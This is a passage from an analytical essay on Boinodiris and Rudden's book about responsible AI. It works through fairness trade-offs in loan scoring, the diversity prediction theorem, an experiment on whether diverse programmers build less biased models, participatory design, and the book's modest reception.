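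Boinodiris could reply that people also wrote the examples used in post-training, so these too are artifacts of human experience. That is fair, and in one family of models Bone and colleagues traced the age bias to the stage where the model learns to imitate such examples. But the hiring firm could inspect all its own files without finding this bias, so it has to test the finished model.

### Why fairness measures conflict

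Suppose the bank from the loan example has dealt with every one of these problems. Its records are accurate, it has plenty of data on market traders, and it predicts the right thing. It must still decide what a fair score is. IBM's free toolkit for finding bias offers more than 70 measures of fairness, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that three natural requirements are almost always incompatible:

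1. *Calibration*: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.9, 90% repay, and likewise for every other score.
2. *Balance for those who repay*: their average score is the same in both groups.
3. *Balance for those who don't repay*: their average score is also the same in both groups.

Suppose 100 clerks and 100 traders apply to the bank, and the only useful thing it knows about them is whether they have savings. In both groups, 90% of people with savings would repay, and 40% of people without savings would. The bank gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.4, which are calibrated. But more clerks than traders have savings, so the groups have different *base rates*, the shares of people who would repay.

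| | Clerks | Traders |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with savings | 80 | 20 |
| Applicants without savings | 20 | 80 |
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Average score of those who would repay | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Average score of those who wouldn't | 0.60 | 0.42 |

If the bank lends only to people who score 0.9, 72 of the 80 clerks who would repay (90%) get a loan, but only 18 of the 50 traders who would repay (36%) do. The bank treats everyone with the same savings alike, yet a trader who would repay is much less likely to get a loan than an equally reliable clerk.

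Algebra shows that a better scoring rule would not help. Let *r* be a group's base rate, *y* the average score of those who would repay and *x* the average score of those who wouldn't. Calibration means that the average score in the whole group equals the base rate, so *ry* + (1 − *r*)*x* = *r*, which rearranges to *x*/(1 − *y*) = *r*/(1 − *r*). If the two balance requirements are met, both groups have the same *x* and *y*, so they must also have the same *r*. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, so the left side is undefined.

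Kleinberg and colleagues use the result to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether American defendants will be arrested again. Critics showed that its errors fell more heavily on Black defendants, which violates balance, while defenders showed that its scores were calibrated.

In the Infosys interview, Boinodiris named equality, equity and meritocracy as rival views of fairness and asked how a model could reflect them. Under the theorem, even one person may be unable to satisfy every requirement she considers fair. Better data can reduce this conflict. For example, a bank could predict traders' repayment more accurately if it looked at their deposits. But as long as its predictions are imperfect and the base rates differ, somebody has to choose which requirement to give up.

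### From artifact to belonging

In 2026, Rudden revised the definition of data that opens the book. Johnson reports that a curator at a Vancouver museum told her that the museum regards the objects in its Indigenous collections as belongings, not artifacts. A collector can extract, catalogue and own an artifact, whereas a belonging requires consent and a continuing relationship with the community it came from. Rudden now thinks of data as belongings too, and wants people to decide whether others may use their data and to be paid for its use.

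Rudden's version is a bigger change than it may seem, because it gives employees a claim of their own. An archaeologist can learn a pot's whole history and still keep the pot. Likewise, the hiring firm could answer nearly all of Boinodiris's questions about who produced its files without giving employees any say over them. The exception is the question about consent, which the firm might satisfy with a signature on their first day. Under Rudden's version, employees still have a claim after they sign. IBM's principle that data belong to their creator doesn't give them this claim, because the manager who wrote a performance review created it, and the employee only appears in it.

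It is less clear that this would reduce bias. People who have good reason to distrust employers or banks may be the first to withhold their data, and the model would then have the least data on the groups it is most likely to disadvantage. Withdrawing consent later is also difficult. Deleting a file does not remove its influence from a model trained on it, and retraining a large model is expensive. A museum can negotiate with a community that has its own representatives, but the women in the firm's files may never have met and have nobody to negotiate for them.

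## Why non-specialists should take part, and how the book was received

The women in the hiring firm's files have nobody to negotiate for them, but the firm could at least ask some of them to help with the model. Boinodiris and Rudden want organisations to do this routinely. In their 2025 article, they say that the book "attempted to teach that we need YOU" and that the world needs a billion more AI-literate people.

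Boinodiris and Rudden want non-specialists to take part because they see the hardest questions about an AI system as social. On Pondering AI, Boinodiris asked whether AI is appropriate for a given job, whether the people who use it gain power from it, and what human behaviour it should encourage. She wants philosophers, linguists, lawyers, psychologists and anthropologists to help answer these questions. In *AI ethics and governance in 2025*, an interview with her employer, Boinodiris (2024) added parents, young people and "everyday people" from different social backgrounds.

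### Literacy without more coding

In the same interview, Boinodiris called literacy the most important ethical issue for AI in 2025, and defined it as the ability to understand, use and evaluate AI. For her, this means asking what data went into a model, how accurate it is and who answers for its output, rather than taking more coding lessons. Speaking to the Infosys Knowledge Institute, she added questions about when someone last audited the model, what the audit looked for, and how much better the model performs than a human. She wants schools to teach this in civics classes as well as in computer science, and museums and libraries to teach it to everyone else.

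Boinodiris also described a talk that she and a friend from Microsoft gave at Duke University to 400 Girl Scout troops. They asked the girls for examples of AI that had treated them unfairly. One girl said that an image generator redrew her father and brothers as cowboys, presidents and astronauts, but showed her, her sisters and her mother in various states of undress. The girl had spotted a bias without writing any code, which is good evidence for Boinodiris's view of literacy.

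But the girl could compare several pictures, while the market trader sees only one refusal. Even if she knows which questions to ask, she may be unable to tell whether the bank's model is biased, because she would need to compare how it treats traders and clerks as groups. Only the bank has those figures, and although literacy helps her demand them, it doesn't oblige the bank to hand them over.

Boinodiris therefore goes too far when she says that nobody can solve problems such as biased algorithms or data privacy without an AI-literate world. Most airline passengers don't know how engineers test a wing, but they fly safely because inspectors know. Boinodiris seems to see the appeal of relying on inspectors, since she hopes that the European Union will show other countries how to certify outside auditors. Such auditors could protect the trader even if she had never heard of training data.

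AI literacy is especially useful to people who have a right they don't know about. Kimberly Nevala, the host of Pondering AI, said she declines facial recognition at airports, and that a passenger behind her was surprised to learn this was possible.

### Separate departments

Boinodiris blames universities for much of the problem. She says they teach AI in engineering schools, separately from the humanities, and have told computing students that they don't need humanities classes. She thinks this is why technologists don't understand disparate impact and companies never think of hiring a philosopher. She wants schools of engineering, government and philosophy to teach AI together.

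*Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check. The researchers collected data on 569 institutions, which produce 86% of American computer science graduates, and analysed the requirements of 66 AI majors and 87 AI minors. About 38% of the majors and 24% of the minors required a course on AI ethics, while 92% of the majors required a general AI course.

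In its description of the book, the publisher complains that nobody teaches or insists on qualities such as fairness and accountability. By 2026 it was wrong to say that nobody taught them, since about 25 majors had a compulsory ethics course, but it was still fair to say that most of the degrees did not insist on them. Muzny and colleagues looked only at programmes in computing departments, however, so they would have missed one run by a philosophy department. They also counted courses without examining their content, and a student can pass an ethics course without ever calculating a selection rate.

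These degrees are also too new to have shaped the habits of engineers already at work. The researchers found 62 AI majors in January 2026 and 73 in April. A compulsory ethics course is also less than Boinodiris asks for, because an engineering school can add one without involving another department. She says that some school systems have built joint programmes, but she doesn't name them.

### The police officers who thought they didn't belong

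Boinodiris's best example of wasted knowledge comes from a very large police department she advised, where experts in policing and social work did not realise how much their knowledge mattered to the models the department planned to use. She says that once such people attend one of her workshops and work through a use of AI they care about, they see that they belong in the conversation.

Non-specialists might notice problems in the data that a programmer would miss. Suppose a police department wants a model to predict where burglaries will happen. A programmer may assume the crime records show where crime occurs. An officer knows that people on some streets report every broken window while people on others have given up calling the police, so the records partly reflect who trusts the police.

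The example shows that the participants felt they belonged, but not that they improved a model. When Nevala asked for a case in which this kind of work had meaningfully changed a product, Boinodiris replied that it happened in every engagement. She illustrated this with the school test and its value of kindness, describing how the group chose its principles but not what the client then built.

She also mentions officers and social workers but not the residents whom the department polices. An officer who knows the records are skewed may have good career reasons to keep quiet. Residents don't have those reasons, and they know things about being stopped and searched that officers don't. Boinodiris's method could include them, since she says she brought neurodivergent people and non-native English speakers into the work on the school test.

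People who are invited to take part may still not speak up. At a U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation event, reported in the foundation's *Understanding and Investing in AI* (2023), Boinodiris said that the hardest part of responsible AI is creating the right organisational culture. Besides the growth mindset and mixed teams that the book recommends, she asks for humility and "psychological safety", meaning that people can object without fearing for their jobs. In a police department, where a constable may have to contradict a superintendent, this safety probably matters most.

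Rudden and Boinodiris put the point about backgrounds more bluntly in 2025, writing that if an AI team looks like a frat house, its technology will too. They credit the idea to the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter, who wrote in 1977 about corporations and, in particular, what happens to the few women in a group made up mostly of men. She found that the majority treated these women as tokens and that the women came under pressure to fit in. Her findings support Rudden and Boinodiris's complaint about lopsided teams, but they also suggest that adding one or two women may not change much.

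### Two guesses and a theorem

The police case, like the loan officer's, justifies including people only if they know something relevant. But Boinodiris wants the widest possible variety of people. In the 2024 interview she said of varied teams, "It's not about morality; it's about math." In the IBM video *Five Pillars of Trustworthy AI*, she asks how many women and minorities are on the team that chooses the data, then says that the wisdom of crowds is "a proven mathematical theory", by which a more diverse group is less likely to make errors.

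She doesn't name the theory. The likeliest candidate is the *diversity prediction theorem* of the social scientist Scott Page. It concerns a group whose members each guess a number and then take the average as the group's guess:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − spread of the guesses

The *spread* is the average squared distance between the members' guesses and the group's guess. Suppose two loan officers estimate how many of the bank's next 100 borrowers will default, and the true number is 10. One guesses 6 and the other 12, so the group's guess is 9 and its squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10. Each guess is 3 away from 9, so the spread is 9, and subtracting it from the average individual squared error of 10 gives the group's squared error of 1.

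This holds for any set of guesses. Each officer's error is the distance from her guess to the group's guess plus the distance from the group's guess to the truth. When we square and average these errors, the cross terms cancel, because the guesses above the average balance those below it. That leaves the spread of the guesses plus the group's squared error.

Page's slides for the National Academies apply the theorem to a famous crowd that guessed the weight of a steer. The average individual squared error was 5,410 and the spread of the guesses was 5,408, so the crowd's squared error was 2. A typical guess was off by about 74 pounds, and the crowd's average was off by less than two. In Good Authority's *Diversity isn't just about justice*, Page calls the difference between a group and its average member a "bonus".

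So far this sounds like what Boinodiris said. But the theorem doesn't imply that a more diverse group makes smaller errors, because a change that increases the spread may also increase the individual errors. Here are three pairs of loan officers, with the true number still 10:

| Guesses | Group's guess | Group's squared error | Average individual squared error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | 9.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
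| 6 and 12 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 and 12 | 7 | 9 | 34 | 25 |

The most diverse pair does worst and the least diverse pair does best. When the officers guessed 2 and 12, the bank would have done better to use the second officer's guess than the average. As *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses, the theorem guarantees only that the group's squared error is no greater than its members' average squared error.

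*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives an example in which diversity more than triples and the squared error becomes over forty times larger. It concludes that the theorem shows little about the effect of diversity unless ability stays the same, and notes that Page makes this point in one of his books.

The theorem is also about the diversity of guesses, not of the people who make them. Two officers of different races who trained at the same bank may both guess 6, while two sisters may guess 6 and 12. Steve Denning's *The Difference*, a summary of Page's book of that name, gives the example of doctors, whose shared training makes them think alike. A group of doctors with varied identities may therefore do no better than one whose members have similar identities. Denning adds that people who differ in identity may sometimes find it harder to work together.

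The theorem also applies to averaged guesses, and the teams Boinodiris has in mind rarely average theirs. They argue about which data to use, and then someone senior decides. In addition, the theorem measures error against a number that everyone is trying to predict, so it can't be used to tell whether they chose the wrong number. A diverse crowd could have predicted the cost of patients' care to the dollar without noticing that cost was the wrong target.

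### Four hundred engineers

A good experiment has tested whether diverse programmers build fairer models. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers each write a program to predict people's mathematical ability from the biographical details on a job application. Each engineer then applied the program to 20,000 new people whose real test scores the researchers knew. To test for discrimination, the researchers also ran the programs on pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

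They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group got training data with realistic gaps in whom it covered, like those in the hiring firm's files. Another got data without these gaps. The other two groups got the data with gaps, one with a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the other with the same reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for the gaps.

Biased data caused most of the bias. Better data reduced it, and about a third of the benefit came, unexpectedly, from engineers working harder when they had better data. The simple reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most of those given it didn't follow its advice and ended up with worse programs than those who had received only the reminder.

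Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers who were women, belonged to minorities, or scored low on a psychological test of unconscious gender bias wrote less discriminatory programs. This counts against the simplest form of the frat house theory.

The results did depend on whose predictions the researchers combined. Two men's programs tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging their predictions didn't remove them. Averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's worked better, because the woman's program was just as accurate but made different mistakes. The diversity prediction theorem implies this improvement when individual errors stay the same size and the predictions differ more, as happened here. Boinodiris could fairly cite this result as a gain in accuracy, but it doesn't show that the combined programs discriminated less.

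The experiment is a weaker test of her main claim. She thinks diverse teams matter because they choose better data, but these engineers could not choose their data. They also worked alone, and the researchers formed "teams" afterwards by averaging, so nobody could point out what a colleague had missed. Most participants were on a training course, where the task was graded homework. Only about 5% (roughly 20 people) were Black or Latino, too few to reveal any but a large difference. Cowgill and colleagues say their paper should not be the final word.

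Later research gives Boinodiris some support but doesn't settle the matter. In a case study, *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), practitioners treated a team of similar people as a warning sign of bias, and emphasized that similar experience matters as well as similar demographics. *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* (2026) identifies six roles that diversity plays, such as bringing in people who question assumptions about a dataset, but says only that diversity "might help" reduce bias. Practitioners see arguments about data that the experiment left out, so their impressions are useful. But they may also believe in diverse teams for other reasons and overestimate how much they help.

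On this evidence, an organisation that can afford either better data or a more varied team of programmers should buy the data first. Boinodiris would no doubt answer that recognising better data takes a varied team. That is plausible, and researchers could test it by letting teams choose their own data.

### Consultation without power

People can also take part without having any influence. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", where an organisation invites people in so that a decision looks more democratic than it is. They trace participatory design to Scandinavia in the 1970s, where workers helped design the technology they would use in their jobs. Since then, they argue, many organisations have continued to hold workshops without committing to let participants shape the design.

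They distinguish three kinds of participation. In *participation as work*, people supply the data and labour that a model needs, often without knowing it, for example when they label photographs to prove to a website that they are human. In *participation as consultation*, designers ask people for their views during short projects. *Participation as justice* is a long-term partnership that benefits both sides.

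The first kind raises a problem for Rudden and Boinodiris's slogan that they need more people involved in creating AI. By this definition, billions of people are already involved, mostly without pay or consent. These people lack a say, and there is no promise of one in the slogan.

Boinodiris's workshops look most like consultation. Sloane and colleagues explain how this goes wrong in city planning, where some authorities require workshops before approving a project. The developer holds the workshop, gets the permit and ignores what people said. Software adds the problem of scale. A supplier may consult nurses carefully at one hospital and then sell the program to 200 others, whose nurses and patients were not consulted. The supplier's profit depends on selling more copies without paying for more consultation.

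Boinodiris and Rudden's closest reply to this objection is the accountable person, who has a funded mandate, collects complaints and protects whistleblowers. Boinodiris told Infosys that people in this role need enough power to shut projects down. It is much better for a workshop's organizers to report to someone with that power than to a marketing department.

Still, the power belongs to an executive. The nurse can complain through the feedback channel without being sacked, but the executive may read her complaint and carry on. Participants would have real influence if they could block a model, or at least make the organisation publish its reasons for overruling them. Rudden's newer view of data as belongings comes closer to giving them that influence, because people who can withhold their data can bargain.

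Sloane and colleagues are more pessimistic still, doubting that companies can make truly just machine learning products given how they earn their money. If they are right, Boinodiris's remedies will disappoint. But a hospital or bank that is going to buy a model anyway must decide whom to ask about it, and the more modest recommendations in the same paper are more useful for that: getting consent, paying people for their work, designing each consultation for its setting, and keeping the partnership going after the launch.

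### Twenty-four books and fifteen ratings

The book's most visible honour is a place on *DisrupTV's Top 24 Books of 2024* (2024), a list from a webcast for business leaders produced by the advisory firm Constellation Research. The list is unranked and ordered alphabetically by title, which puts the book first. IBM's biography of Boinodiris, however, says that Constellation Research nominated it the "#1 book to read in 2024".

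DisrupTV chose the 24 books from those of more than 70 writers who had appeared on the show that year, so a guest had about a one in three chance of making the list. Rudden was a guest on episode 371 with Elliott Parker, whose book is also on the list, according to Constellation Research's *AI Accessibility & Leadership Innovation*. Being chosen is a compliment, but a much smaller one than IBM's biography suggests.

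Other praise has come from hosts interviewing one of the book's authors. Hosts seldom invite authors whose books they dislike, and they criticize a guest's book even less often. Nevala, who advises clients at the software company SAS, called the book "fantastic" while introducing Boinodiris on her podcast. The Innovation Show's *LIVE SHOW* (2023) featured the book two months after publication, in an interview recorded at a festival in Graz, Austria, and its host called Boinodiris "brilliant".

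Readers with no such ties have left few ratings or reviews. The book has 15 ratings on Goodreads, averaging about 4.1 out of 5. Eight readers gave it five stars, and two gave it one or two stars. Only two readers wrote reviews. Helen, in September 2025, liked its logical, easily understood sections and recommended it as a solid overview. Rod Naquin, two years earlier, found it "so abstract it's kinda meaningless" and thought it pretended to be humane while being technocratic.

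Helen and Naquin may have wanted different things from the book. Helen writes that it built on what she already knew, so perhaps she could supply the examples Naquin found missing. His second criticism, that the book sounds as though managers wrote it for other managers, is more serious because the book asks ordinary people to take part. Fifteen ratings are too few to show which reader is more typical.

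The book seems not to have been reviewed in a scholarly journal or major newspaper, assigned in a university course, or cited in an academic paper. This is common for independently published books and is little indication of quality. But it means no specialist has publicly checked the book's claims, including those about data and supercomputers.

Boinodiris and Rudden wanted to reach firefighters, nurses and teachers. But they have mostly promoted the book to people who manage technology or advise those who do: the Chamber of Commerce Foundation's audience, DisrupTV's viewers and visitors to a business festival. Rudden has also spoken about AI literacy at an AI governance conference run by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Her interview on Trending in Education is an exception, since teachers may well listen to it.

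Managers are a useful audience for the chapters on roles and culture, because they can create the roles and pay for the workshops. But most of them already have a say in decisions about AI. Nurses may have bought the book too, but Goodreads doesn't record its users' jobs, so it can't show whether they did. The clearest case of either author reaching people outside the profession is Boinodiris's talk to the Girl Scouts.
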